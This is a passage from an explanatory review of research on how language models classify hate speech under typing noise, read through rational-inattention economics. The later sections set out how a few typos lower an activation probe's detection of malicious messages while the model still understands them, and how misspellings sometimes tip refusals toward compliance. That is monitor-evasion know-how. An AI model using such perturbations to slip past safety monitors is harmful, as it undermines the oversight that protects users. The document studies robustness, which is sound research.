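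With r/λ still at 2 but only 20% of posts hateful, the best strategy flags 47% of the hateful posts and 1.6% of the harmless ones. If less than about 12% are hateful, the decision maker does best to pass everything without reading it, which is right more than 88% of the time. For the random tweets in HATEDAY, of which 0.7% were hateful, λ would have to be below about 0.2 for reading to be worthwhile. A real platform would presumably value catching a hateful post more than passing a harmless one, which the theory can represent with different rewards. But a λ estimated on a balanced test set with equal rewards doesn't predict how a classifier would behave on ordinary traffic.

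The exponential form of the rule also depends on measuring the cost of information by mutual information. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) showed in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that other measures lead to other choice rules. So the theory has no single formula for converting labels into λ, although the one based on mutual information is the most common starting point.

### Two tests of consistency

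Before estimating λ, researchers can check whether the choices fit the theory, meaning that some set of rewards and information costs would make them optimal. Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean proved in 2015 that choices fit if and only if they satisfy two conditions.

The "no improving action switches" condition concerns how the decision maker uses information. It requires that switching all the texts with one label to the other label would not increase the total reward. For example, if correctly flagging a post and correctly passing one earn the same reward, a classifier fails the condition when most of the posts it passes are hateful, because flagging all of those posts would earn more.

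On a balanced test set with equal rewards, this is easy to satisfy. A classifier passes if it flags a larger share of the hateful posts than of the harmless ones, as every classifier in the table does except the reversed one. It is harder when hate is rare. The classifier in the earlier example caught 63 of 70 hateful posts but wrongly flagged 993 harmless ones. With equal rewards it fails, because flagging nothing would earn more. The same labels pass if catching a hateful post is worth at least 16 times as much as leaving a harmless one unflagged. A researcher who can choose the rewards afterwards can therefore make many sets of labels look rational.

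The condition called "no improving attention cycles" requires that a decision maker could not raise their expected total score by exchanging levels of attention between situations. Suppose someone is 90% accurate when a correct answer earns 1 point and 70% accurate when it earns 2. Their expected total is 0.9 + 1.4 = 2.3 points. Exchanging the two levels of attention would raise it to 0.7 + 1.8 = 2.5 points with the same total attention, so this person violates the condition. The test therefore needs at least two situations.

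A system that passes both tests chooses as if it were weighing rewards against information costs, but the tests don't show that it calculates either.

### From image classifiers to language models

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, applied these tests to 200 neural networks of five designs that sorted small photographs into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. The final version appeared in 2024, with Jain as a third author. Within each design, the researchers compared 20 networks trained for between 10 and 200 passes through the images. They treated each network as a separate decision maker, with its own rewards but the same penalty function for acquiring information.

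All five designs passed both tests by a margin the researchers call large. The margin was about 20 times larger when each of the 20 networks could have its own rewards than when they all had to share one set. This is expected, since a model with more free parameters usually fits better, but it also means that much of the good fit comes from the rewards.

The rewards are hard to interpret because many sets of rewards satisfy the conditions equally well. The researchers chose the simplest set, with as few non-zero rewards as possible. For one design, VGG16, the reward was 171 for recognising trucks and 1.4 for recognising ships, and they concluded that the network gave trucks about 100 times the priority of ships. But with a slightly different training schedule, the same design had rewards of 12 for trucks and 146 for ships. The priorities seem to depend more on the choice among equally good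 solutions than on the network.

In a more useful experiment, the researchers trained networks on images with several levels of random noise, fitted the economic model to the networks' decisions, and used it to predict the accuracy of networks trained at a noise level in between. The predictions for individual classes were off by at most 5.9 percentage points, which suggests that a model with a few hundred numbers can describe how accuracy changes with noise. A smooth curve drawn through the measured accuracies might predict as well, so it would be a good baseline for judging what the economic theory adds. The noise was also in the training images, whereas a moderation classifier has to handle noise in the posts it labels after training.

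Language models entered this line of work with *Identifying Hate Speech Peddlers in Online Platforms* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2024), which used a language model as a sensor to extract a few features from a user's comments. A separate statistical program combined these features with earlier decisions to judge whether the user was spreading hate. In a chain of such agents, later ones eventually ignored their own evidence and copied the earlier decisions, which were sometimes wrong. The study didn't test for rational inattention.

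*Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2025) added the test. In its hate-speech example, an agent assigned comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus to six levels of severity. The estimated rewards were generally highest for correct labels, and highest of all for recognising the most severe level. This is desirable in a moderation system, but the example used only 200 pairs of true and assigned labels, an average of fewer than six for each of the 36 possible combinations.

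Unlike a plain prompted classifier, the agent also combined a language model with a statistical program. The language model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a comment was dehumanising or indicated violence, and the program then chose the level with the best expected result. The researchers had designed the program to maximise expected reward, so it is not very surprising that the whole agent looked like a reward maximiser. A second example, on product reviews, used GPT-4o mini to show that the method also works with a closed model. Zhao and Abdi's experiment is closer to ordinary moderation, because their models receive a text and return a label directly.

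### Two meanings of "attention"

"Attention" means different things in rational inattention and in transformers. In the economic theory, it is how much a decision maker learns before choosing, and researchers infer it from the choices. In a transformer, it is a set of weights that the model computes for every token, which researchers can read directly if they have access to the model. When Zhao and Abdi write that a model with a higher λ "pays less attention" to the text, they mean that its labels contain less information about the truth, and they did not examine its attention weights. How widely a model spreads those weights does not determine whether its labels are correct.

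Jain and Krishnamurthy describe the transformer's attention as a special type of rational inattention. They offer this as a parallel that motivates their approach, and their tests use only the agents' decisions. Nguyen and Zhu (2026), in *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention*, a paper from June 2026, tried to make the connection exact. They showed that a head's attention weights are the unique solution to this problem: choose weights that maximise

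Σᵢ αᵢsᵢ + τ·H(α),

where sᵢ are the match scores, H is the attention entropy and τ = √d. The first part favours putting all the weight on the best-matching token. The second favours spreading it, and so acts like a charge for concentrating.

With only two tokens, the solution is ln(α/(1 − α)) = (s₁ − s₂)/τ, where α is the weight on the first token. This has the same form as the equation for accuracy, ln(P/(1 − P)) = r/λ. The difference in scores, s₁ − s₂, corresponds to the reward r, and τ corresponds to the information cost λ.

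The mathematics is correct, but the shared form means less than it seems to, because any softmax solves a problem of this kind, whether or not it has anything to do with attention. Developers also fix τ when they choose the length of the vectors, whereas λ depends on how accurately the model labels text. Two models with vectors of length 64 both have τ = 8, even if one labels hate speech far more accurately and therefore has a much lower λ. Finally, one formula gives the weight of a token within a single head, while the other gives the probability of the final label, which the model reaches only after many heads and layers.

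Nguyen and Zhu tested two small, old models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-125M, on text prediction rather than hate speech. A more direct test would estimate λ for several open models from their labels on noisy posts, then check whether the models with a higher λ also have more diffuse attention on those posts. The results of Huang and colleagues and of Ostmeier and colleagues suggest that any such relationship would be modest and vary between models.

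## July 2026: Four commercial models at eleven noise levels

Zhao and Abdi tested an older and a newer commercial model from both OpenAI (GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2) and Google (Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5). They wanted to know how accuracy falls as noise increases, and whether one number per model, the unit information cost λ, could describe the result. The accuracy figures are informative on their own, but Zhao and Abdi's interpretation of λ as a stable trait of a model is much harder to support.

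### The experiment

The main test used 400 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, 200 hateful and 200 harmless. Zhao and Abdi added noise by choosing words at random, each with probability p, and then altering them. They did this at eleven noise levels, from p = 0 (no words altered) to p = 1 (every word altered). One pass through all the levels gives 4,400 labels per model.

Even at p = 0.1, a 20-word comment has two altered words on average and only a 12% chance of having none (0.9²⁰). But if the hate depends on a single word, that word remains intact in 90% of cases. At p = 0, the comments still contain their original spelling errors.

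The zero-shot prompt asked for a label without giving any labelled examples, so the models could not learn from it what a distorted hateful comment looks like. Zhao and Abdi also sent the comments in batches where every comment had the same true label, which could have affected the answers.

### How GPT-5.2's errors changed

GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 0.885 without added noise to 0.595 at p = 1. Guessing would give 0.5. The two kinds of error moved in opposite directions:

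| GPT-5.2 | p = 0 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments missed | 11% | 79% |
| Harmless comments correctly passed | 88% | 98% |
| Accuracy | 88.5% | 59.5% |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.34 | 0.05 |

The last row is a calculation from the paper's figures. At p = 0, the model flagged 89% of the hateful comments and 12% of the harmless ones, or 50.5% of all comments. At p = 1, it flagged 21% and 2%, or 11.5% overall. Write h(x) for −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x), the uncertainty in nats about a yes-or-no answer with probability x. Mutual information is the uncertainty about the model's label minus what remains once the true label is known:

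p = 0: h(0.505) − ½[h(0.89) + h(0.12)] ≈ 0.693 − 0.357 = 0.336

p = 1: h(0.115) − ½[h(0.21) + h(0.02)] ≈ 0.357 − 0.306 = 0.051

The labels lost about 85% of their information, and most of what remained was in the flags. At p = 1 the model flagged 46 comments, of which 42 were hateful, so a flag was right 91% of the time, slightly more often than on the original comments (88%). It passed 354, of which 158 were hateful, so a pass was very weak evidence that a comment was not hateful. Reviewers who check only flagged posts would never see those 158.

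The rise in correctly passed harmless comments suggests that noise made it harder for GPT-5.2 to tell hateful comments from harmless ones and also made it less likely to flag comments of either kind. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions, can measure these effects separately. It treats the classifier as if it gave each comment a hate score and flagged those above a cutoff. The usual version assumes that the scores of hateful and harmless comments follow two bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, the paper's error rates imply that the centres of the curves are 2.40 standard deviations apart at p = 0 and 1.25 apart at p = 1.

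With the best cutoff, a separation of 1.25 would give an accuracy of about 73%. By this estimate, roughly 15 of the 29 points lost came from weaker evidence and 14 from a cutoff that had become too high for a balanced test. The split is imprecise because it depends on a false positive rate based on four comments out of 200. Uncertainty in that rate alone means the accuracy with the best cutoff could be between about 66% and 81%. A prompted classifier has no explicit cutoff to lower, but a prompt that warned of distorted spelling, or asked for a score instead of a label, might catch some of the missed hate but also raise more false alarms.

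### From noise level to predicted accuracy

To describe the whole curve with one λ, Zhao and Abdi let the hiding rate, the chance that noise makes a hateful comment look harmless, grow with the noise level:

q = αp^β.

At p = 0 nothing is hidden. At p = 1 the hiding rate is α, so α sets how much hate the heaviest noise conceals, and β sets how early the concealment begins. For example, with α = 0.8:

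| Hiding rate | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| β = 1 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| β = 2 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.80 |

An idealised comment shows where such a formula could come from. If the hate depends on one word, and any change to that word hides it, then q = p, so α and β are both 1. If either of two words would reveal the hate, noise has to alter both to hide it, so q = p² and β is 2. Real comments mix such cases, and a model can often recognise an altered word. The formula summarises this conveniently but doesn't follow from rational inattention.

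The next step is to label the comment based on its appearance. If a correct label earns a reward of 1 and as many comments look hateful as harmless, the basic equation, ln(P/(1 − P)) = 1/λ, gives the probability P that the label matches the comment's appearance.

The simplest version of the model keeps this P at every noise level. A harmless comment gets the right label with probability P. A hateful one gets the right label with probability P if it still looks hateful, and 1 − P if it looks harmless. On a balanced test,

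predicted accuracy = ½P + ½[(1 − q)P + q(1 − P)] = P − q(P − ½).

The first part, P, is the accuracy without added noise. The second part is the loss, which grows with the hiding rate until the prediction falls to 50% at q = 1.

For GPT-5.2, the fitted model predicts an accuracy of 0.832 at p = 0, so the basic equation gives λ = 1/ln(0.832/0.168), or about 0.63. At p = 1 it predicts 0.564. In the simplest version, 0.832 − 0.332q must then equal 0.564, so q is about 0.81. Both values are calculated back from the paper's predicted accuracies and assume the reward of 1.

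In a fuller version, the decision maker also adjusts to the noise. As more hateful comments come to look harmless, "harmless" becomes the better default, and the general rule of Matějka and McKay lowers the probability of flagging anything. This version can produce the same two predicted accuracies with a hiding rate of only 0.56 at p = 1. The versions disagree about the errors behind that accuracy:

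| GPT-5.2 at p = 1 | Observed | Default stays fixed | Default adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments missed | 79% | 70% | 85% |
| Harmless comments correctly passed | 98% | 83% | 98% |
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

The last two columns are calculated from the paper's predictions. With a fixed default, noise cannot affect harmless comments, which contradicts the observed rise from 88% to 98%. The adjusting default overpredicts missed hateful comments but explains the rise well. This is probably the best argument for using rational inattention here, since hiding alone would not produce the rise. Signal detection with a moving cutoff can describe the same change but doesn't explain why the cutoff moves.

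Accuracy alone is also not enough to identify the hiding rate, q, because values of 0.81 and 0.56 give the same accuracy at both ends of the curve. Interpreting q as the share of hate that noise conceals would require fitting the two error rates separately.

### How well the model fits

GPT-5.2's observed accuracy was 5.3 points above the prediction at p = 0 and 3.1 points above it at p = 1. Accuracy fell by 29.0 points over that range, compared with a predicted 26.8. The prediction was fairly close for the overall drop but noticeably too low at p = 0.

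Zhao and Abdi give no confidence intervals. If the 400 comments are independent, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about ±3.1 points around 88.5% and ±4.8 points around 59.5%. The gap at p = 1 could easily be chance, but the gap at p = 0 is too large for that, so the curve probably has the wrong shape for this model. Because the prediction is too low at both ends, it is probably too high somewhere in between.

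The shared parameters may cause part of the misfit. In the first fit, each model has its own λ but all four use the same α and β, so six parameters describe 44 accuracies. A fit this close with so few parameters would be hard to get if the models behaved very differently. However, the fit has no separate parameter for a model whose accuracy falls faster or later than the others'.

Zhao presented the work in May 2026, before the paper came out. According to a release from the Acoustical Society of America (2026), Zhao first tested whether the language models behaved like rational decision makers, then found that the fitted economic model accurately predicted how performance changed between conditions. As with the image classifiers, a smooth curve would be a useful baseline. One could fit both the curve and the economic model to the results at p = 0, 0.5 and 1, then compare their predictions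 for the other eight levels.

### The consistency test

GPT-5.2 satisfies "no improving action switches", one of Caplin and Dean's two conditions for rational choice, at the lowest and highest noise levels. On a balanced test with equal rewards, this shows only that the model did better than guessing.

The "no improving attention cycles" condition, which compares levels of attention across situations, is even less informative here because Zhao and Abdi varied the noise but never the rewards. No classifier can fail the condition when rewards are equal. For example, if a correct label is worth 1 point at every noise level, GPT-5.2 averages 0.885 + 0.595 = 1.48 points on two comments, one at each noise extreme, and swapping the two accuracies leaves the total unchanged.

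Experiments on people get around this by changing what a correct answer is worth. In one, described in lecture slides from Columbia University, participants chose between two actions in four decision problems. Their average accuracy, calculated from the choice rates on the slides, rose from 67% in the first problem to about 76% in the fourth. According to the slides, someone who receives a fixed amount of evidence in these problems should choose the same way whatever the prize, so a change in accuracy between problems is a sign that people adjusted how much they learned. Even so, 17% of the participants violated the attention condition and 2% violated the other one.

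A similar experiment on a language model could vary the stakes described in the prompt. With λ = 0.63, the theory predicts that doubling the reward should raise GPT-5.2's accuracy on the original comments from the fitted 83% to about 96%. If the model instead extracts a fixed amount of evidence from each comment, its accuracy should not change. The July results don't distinguish between these two possibilities, so they don't show that the models weigh rewards against information costs.

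There is also some doubt about how λ prices information. Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, found that people paid more attention when the incentives were higher, but in a way that didn't match a cost proportional to mutual information. A more flexible cost fitted better, partly because it allowed some situations to be harder to tell apart than others. Implicit hate is likewise harder to recognise than an open threat, but a single price per unit of information treats the two alike.

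### What λ can do for a platform

Zhao defends the approach mainly on practical grounds. Language models are expensive to run at scale, particularly when they have to explain every decision, but estimating λ requires only the labels. The method therefore works on closed commercial models, and it replaces a long table of accuracies with an easy-to-read ranking. Zhao accepts that language models differ from people and treats the decision maker as a useful way to picture a trade-off between performance and the amount of computation. In the Acoustical Society of America release, Zhao suggests that the results could help platforms identify when a person needs to review a post.

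This last use seems realistic, but it depends much more on the accuracy curve than on λ, which adds nothing once a platform knows the error rate at each level of distortion. The platform would have to estimate how distorted an incoming post is, for instance by counting the words that aren't in a dictionary, and look up the expected error rate at that level. For GPT-5.2, it should then send some of the heavily distorted posts that the model passed to human reviewers, since those are where the missed hate is.

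The cost λ is measured in units of reward, not in dollars or seconds of processing. A provider could halve a model's price without changing λ, and a large model can have a lower λ than a small one even if it does far more computation per comment.

### Whether λ is a stable trait of a model

On comments without added noise, where the hiding rate is zero, λ only restates accuracy. Calculated directly from GPT-5.2's observed accuracies, λ would be 0.49 at p = 0 (88.5% accuracy) and 2.60 at p = 1 (59.5%), a fivefold range of information costs for the same model with the same prompt.

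The extended model keeps λ constant across noise levels by attributing the decline to the hiding rate. That choice is legitimate, and it makes sense if noise destroys evidence that no reader could recover. But it makes the constancy of λ an assumption of the model. A very bad fit could have undermined that assumption, but a reasonable fit doesn't show that λ is a property of GPT-5.2 in the way that its vocabulary is.

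λ also does not measure how well a model withstands noise. The first fit implies that all four models lose 26 to 27 points between p = 0 and p = 1. Since α and β are shared, λ mostly moves the predicted curve up or down. In the version with an adjusting default, for example, a hiding rate of 0.56 produces a loss of about 27 points whether the model starts at 80% or 90%.

For example, one hypothetical model's accuracy might fall steadily from 95% to 65% as noise increases, and another's from 85% to 75%. Both average 80% over the eleven levels, so a fit with shared α and β would give them similar values of λ, even though the second is clearly more robust. A lower λ therefore means that a model was more accurate over the whole test, including on the original comments, and a reader who takes it as a robustness score could choose the less robust model.

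Giving each model its own α and β would fix this. Each model has eleven accuracies and 22 error rates, so the data could support three parameters per model. If the separate values turned out to be nearly equal, that would mean the models lose accuracy at much the same rate despite their differences, which a fit that assumes equal values can't establish.

Zhao and Abdi repeated the test with 1,000 comments and three different mixtures of noise, which is a more demanding check. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 changed places in the ranking when the mixture changed. If robustness were a stable trait, one would expect at least the order of the models to stay the same.

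There are two plausible explanations. The mixtures may favour different models because models with different tokenisers or training data can have difficulty with different kinds of distortion. λ would then depend on both the model and the type of noise. Or the two values may be so close that their order is due to chance. With 400 comments, the sampling error in GPT-5.2's accuracy at p = 0 alone corresponds to values of λ from about 0.42 to 0.57. With 1,000 comments at the same accuracy, the range would still be about 0.44 to 0.54. Using all eleven noise levels should narrow these ranges, though by less than the number of labels suggests, because the same comments appear at every level.

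A bootstrap would help to separate these explanations without new queries to the models. It draws 1,000 comments at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, keeps all the labels for each one, and re-estimates every λ. After several thousand repetitions, the spread of the estimates gives a confidence interval for each λ, and the share of repetitions in which GPT-5.2 has the lower λ shows how stable the order is. If the order were stable within each mixture but differed between mixtures, the type of noise would be the likely cause.

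The strong form of the claim fails under both explanations, because the ranking of GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 either depends on the noise or is too uncertain to report.

### Whether people could still read the comments

Zhao and Abdi used the corpus's original labels at every noise level and did not have anyone read the noisy versions. That is reasonable when a few words are misspelled, but at p = 1 a person might also fail to recognise some of what they count as missed hate.

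Experiments on reading suggest that this is a real concern. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, recorded the eye movements of 30 students reading 80 sentences in which about 40% of the words had letters in the wrong order. The students answered questions about the sentences accurately, but they read more slowly, and half of them reported a few words that they hadn't understood. The cost depended on where in the word the change was:

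| Position of the changed letters | Words per minute | Slower by |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 255 | – |
| Inside the word | 227 | 12% |
| End of the word | 189 | 26% |
| Beginning of the word | 163 | 36% |

Replacing letters hinders reading much more than reordering them. In an earlier experiment that Rayner and colleagues describe, reading took two to four times as long when letters were replaced, and comprehension suffered in every condition except the mildest, which replaced letters inside words with similar-looking ones. So people can cope when 40% of words are altered in an easy way, but this is weak evidence of how they would cope if every word were altered, possibly in harder ways.

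Readers use context to fill in missing text, but heavy noise damages the context too. According to an article from the University of Colorado Boulder (2026), the scrambled passages that circulate online are easy to read partly because the text is so predictable, and comprehension quickly breaks down when the scrambling is more extreme or the words are harder to predict. A short, hostile comment without its surrounding thread is probably less predictable than those passages.

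Suppose, for example, that people could no longer find any hate in 60 of the 200 hateful comments at p = 1, and that GPT-5.2 had labelled all 60 harmless. If those comments then counted as harmless, the model's accuracy would be 74.5% instead of 59.5% (42 + 60 + 196 = 298 of 400 comments correct). The figure of 60 is invented, and nobody has measured the real one for these texts.

The gap also makes the hiding rate harder to interpret. When q is high, noise may have hidden the hate from everyone, or only from the classifier. A platform would worry mainly about the second case, in which the targets of a post can still read it. Asking several people to label even 100 of the comments at three or four noise levels would give a human accuracy curve to compare with the models' curves. The distance between the human curve and a model's curve would be a better measure of that model's weakness than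 its drop from p = 0.

This problem least affects results at the first few of the eleven noise levels, up to about p = 0.3, where the labels are most trustworthy. These levels also matter most for ordinary posts. An average over all eleven levels, or a λ fitted to them, gives much of its weight to text that hardly anyone would post.

### Comments that shared a prompt

A model's label for one comment can depend on the other comments in the prompt, as in the long lists that Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested. In Zhao and Abdi's test, all the comments in a prompt had the same true label.

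Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, measured how batching affects harm decisions on comments from the same corpus. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters rated 2,000 comments, 25 at a time, then rated them again in new random batches. The new batches changed 13% to 16% of the decisions, while renaming the comments' identifiers or rewording the instruction changed at most 6.5%. For four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, new batches changed 8% to 15%.

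Overall performance stayed almost the same because label changes in one direction largely cancelled those in the other. Similar accuracy in two runs is therefore weak evidence that their labels match. Xie and Alanwar show that the share of differing labels equals the sum of the two error rates minus twice the share of comments that both runs mislabel. Two runs of GPT-5.2 that are each 88.5% accurate could differ on between 0% and 23% of the comments.

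In random batches, much of this effect behaves like noise, but sorting batches by true label could create a systematic error. When a model labels a whole batch, its earlier labels become part of the input for each later one. Xie and Alanwar tested this by editing the earlier labels just before the model gave the next one. When they set all the earlier labels to the lowest level of harm, 25% to 69% of the following harm decisions changed, depending on the model. Setting them all to the highest level changed 19% to 54%. They put little weight on these results because a model would not normally give such uniform labels to a random batch, but uniform "harmless" labels would be expected in a batch that contains only harmless comments.

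Any error from batching in the July study could go in either direction. If the model tends to repeat its earlier labels, batching would exaggerate GPT-5.2's loss of accuracy. Without added noise, most labels in a batch of hateful comments would be "hateful", so the model would get more of the doubtful cases right, raising the start of the curve. At p = 1, most labels in the same batch would be "harmless", so the model would get more of the few recognisable comments wrong, lowering the end. A model that instead judges each comment by contrast with its neighbours would show the opposite pattern.

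Results from commercial models are more reassuring about batching in general. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 3,962 expert-labelled tweets about content moderation. Six lost less than two points of accuracy when the batch grew from one tweet to 100, which cut the cost by over 80%. The tasks were different, including whether a tweet was relevant and what its topic was, and the researchers measured accuracy but not how many individual labels changed. They also shuffled the tweets before forming the batches. Several models became more accurate at identifying topics in larger batches, and Pipal and colleagues suggest that the models learned from the neighbouring tweets how common each category was. Neighbouring comments would reveal far more in a batch where every comment has the same true label.

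Sorted batches also make the results less certain than they would be with 400 independent comments, because errors within a batch tend to occur together. If each batch held 20 comments and the errors in a batch had a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the accuracy would be 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large as for independent comments. The 400 comments would then give about as much information as 138 independent ones, and the interval around GPT-5.2's accuracy at p = 0 would widen from ±3.1 to ±5.3 points. The intervals for λ would also widen, making the change in order between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 still harder to interpret.

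Xie and Alanwar recommend one comment per prompt for ambiguous decisions. Providers often charge less for instructions repeated across requests, so this may not cost much more than batching. Repeating the July test with one comment per prompt at p = 0, 0.3 and 1 would take 1,200 requests per model and would show whether the sorted batches affected the size of the loss.

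## 2026: What typing errors do inside a language model

Zhao and Abdi could see only the labels that commercial models returned. With an open model, researchers can also record its internal state at each token in each layer and measure how a typing error changes it. These changes matter for activation probes, which classify a text from that state. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found that about three typing errors per message cut one probe's detection rate for malicious messages from 97.4% to 85.4%. The language model itself usually still interpreted the misspelled messages correctly.

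### How a model recovers a misspelled word

Models seem to piece broken words back together in their early and middle layers. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split ordinary one-token words into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts", and checked in each layer whether the state at the last piece was closest to the model's entry for the whole word. In Llama2-7B, the share of split words that matched peaked at over 80%, around layer 15. For words with a typing error, the share that matched the correct spelling peaked at about 40%, and a third of the misspelled words did not match in any layer. A missing match doesn't prove that the model failed to recover the word's meaning, since the rest of the sentence may supply it.

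Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested whether models need these recovered words. They gave three models correctly spelled questions split into single characters and removed the part of each model's internal state that corresponded to the recovered words. Accuracy fell substantially when the removal began in the early layers but hardly changed when it began in late ones, presumably because the models had already used the words by then.

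The share of words a model recovers is still a poor guide to its robustness. On one set of science questions, Qwen2.5-7B recovered at most 54% of the words and lost 2.3 points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered 70% and lost 35.8 points.

In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) asked models to name a word from its definition. For each model, they kept only the definitions it answered correctly when they were spelled correctly, then added a typing error to one important word. Accuracy fell from 100% to 86% for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and to 95% for the 27-billion version.

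They also switched off the 0.5% of neurons, the network's individual units, that responded most strongly to errors. In the smallest model, this lowered accuracy from 86% to 73% on misspelled definitions, but also from 100% to 84% on clean ones, so these neurons are not dedicated to correcting spelling. The method also can't distinguish neurons that repair an error from neurons that the error disturbs.

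A model that recovers the meaning of a message may still not answer it normally. According to *Broken Tokens?*, models without instruction tuning (the training that teaches a model to answer requests) often understand text split into unusual tokens, but treat it as misspelled and imitate the supposed mistakes. Instruction-tuned models learn to treat the request and the answer as separate turns, so they can reply fluently to a badly written message.

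### The same text in different tokens

A typing error changes the letters of a word and often how the tokeniser splits it. Retokenisation experiments isolate the second effect by giving a model the same text in a different but valid sequence of tokens.

In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (June 2026), Jain, Day and Can measured how far retokenising a programming task moved the internal state at the task's last token in OLMo-2-7B at successive stages of its training. The average shift shrank during training in all the layers they report except the last, where it grew. Typing errors produced the same pattern. Only a rescaling step separates the last layer from the one before it, so the growth there probably comes more from the scale of the numbers than from any new difficulty in interpreting the text.

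The trained model did match retokenised text to the normal version. After it processed a retokenised copy of a passage, its average surprisal on the normal version fell from about 2.5 nats per token to 0.06.

But retokenisation still affected its answers. Given the same number of attempts, the instruction-tuned version solved fewer programming tasks from retokenised prompts than from misspelled ones. The comparison may favour the misspelled prompts, because Jain and colleagues put typing errors only in the plain-language description of each task.

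Most of this evidence comes from English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested three instruction-tuned models in 27 languages. Random retokenisation lowered average performance by 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. English was comparatively stable, while languages whose words the tokeniser normally splits into more pieces were more sensitive. Fine-tuning on varied tokenisations reduced the losses, and fine-tuning on English alone also helped in other languages.

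### A disturbance that fades within ten tokens

David and colleagues measured how a single typing error affects three instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They took prompts of 100 to 300 words and replaced a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. For this measurement they used only errors that left the number of tokens in the word unchanged, so splitting the word into more tokens can't explain the results.

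The internal state at a token is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow with a length and a direction. The error barely changed the arrow's length but turned it by 43 to 56 degrees on average, depending on the model and layer. If the arrow has length R and turns by an angle θ, its tip moves by

2R·sin(θ/2),

which is 0.85R for 50 degrees and 0.09R for 5 degrees. The score of a linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, so this distance limits how far an error can move the score.

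The rotation was much smaller at the following tokens and fell below 15% of its original size within about ten. The model processes each later token using that token's own content and all the preceding text, of which the misspelled word is only a small part.

The 43 to 56 degrees apply to the altered token itself. Many probes use only the last token of a message, where the rotation depends on how close the error is. These are averages for the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B:

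| Change | Distance from the last token | Rotation at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong neighbouring key | 10 tokens | 4.7° |
| Missing space after punctuation | 10 tokens | 3.4° |
| Full stop instead of a question mark | 1 token | 7.9° |
| Most disruptive punctuation change tested | 1 token | 26.4° |
| An entirely different message | – | 34.6° |

One wrong punctuation mark at the end could move the state about three quarters as far as replacing the whole message. The rotation further along was 1.6 to 2 times as large with two typing errors as with one.

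This explains how a model can answer normally while a probe fails. When the model writes its answer, it can attend to every token of the message, most of which are intact. The probe uses only the state at one token, and it was trained on clean text. A shift in that state can push the score below the probe's threshold without making the request harder for the model to understand.

A few typing errors change a model's answers less than many do. David and colleagues had another language model compare 594 pairs of answers to clean and misspelled prompts. It judged that the tested model had understood the request in the same way in 94.6% of the pairs. The share of answers that were equivalent in substance, which varied by model and type of prompt, fell from 82–96% with a few errors per message to 50–76% with an error in every second word. Among the malicious prompts, errors changed the decision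 to refuse or comply in 27 of 294 pairs, 15 of them towards complying.

### Layers and attention heads

In *How Perturbations Propagate* (September 2026), Chan, Liu and colleagues compared how six kinds of change to 300 Wikipedia passages affected four GPT-2 models and two small Qwen2.5 models. They altered characters at random, imitated keyboard errors, replaced tokens, replaced words, substituted synonyms and shuffled tokens.

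Whether keyboard errors or random tokens looked more harmful depended on the measure. With 30% of the text altered, keyboard errors changed GPT-2's continuation of a passage more than random tokens did (0.80 against 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1). But random tokens raised average surprisal per token more, from 3.9 nats on clean text to 8.6, compared with 7.2 for keyboard errors.

In GPT-2, random characters and keyboard errors left the layers' states least similar to those for clean text, while shuffling left them fairly similar. Some of this difference is an artefact of comparing tokens by position. A typing error often adds tokens, so the fiftieth token of the noisy passage may belong to a different word from the fiftieth of the clean one. David and colleagues avoided this problem in their rotation measurements by keeping the number of tokens fixed.

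Attention heads reacted differently depending on their usual function. Some heads help to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The more strongly a head did this, the more keyboard errors tended to spread out its attention (correlation 0.31). The correlation was negative for heads that focus on the previous token (−0.22). Tsuji and colleagues also found that the heads that reacted most distinctively to typing errors tended to attend more widely. In their two larger Gemma models, however, switching off these heads did less damage than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads.

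To see which attention heads mattered, Chan and colleagues replaced one head's output on noisy text with its output on clean text and measured how much of GPT-2's performance returned. Heads that tend to copy the token they attend to restored the most performance, although they may be influential in general. The technique requires the clean and noisy texts to have the same number of tokens, so the researchers used it only for replaced and shuffled tokens. The results are therefore not direct evidence about typing errors.

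They also compared random replacement tokens with tokens chosen to do the most damage at the same positions. The chosen tokens raised GPT-2's surprisal to 11.0 nats, compared with 8.5 for the random ones, which supports testing random and deliberate noise separately. All six models have at most about 1.5 billion parameters and lack the instruction tuning that *Broken Tokens?* links to robustness, so current chat models may respond quite differently.

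### Detection at a fixed false positive rate

Most messages to a chatbot are harmless, so developers of a monitor that checks every message have to limit false alarms. They often set the monitor's threshold so that it flags a fixed share of harmless messages, such as 1%, and report the share of malicious messages it catches, which is the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate.

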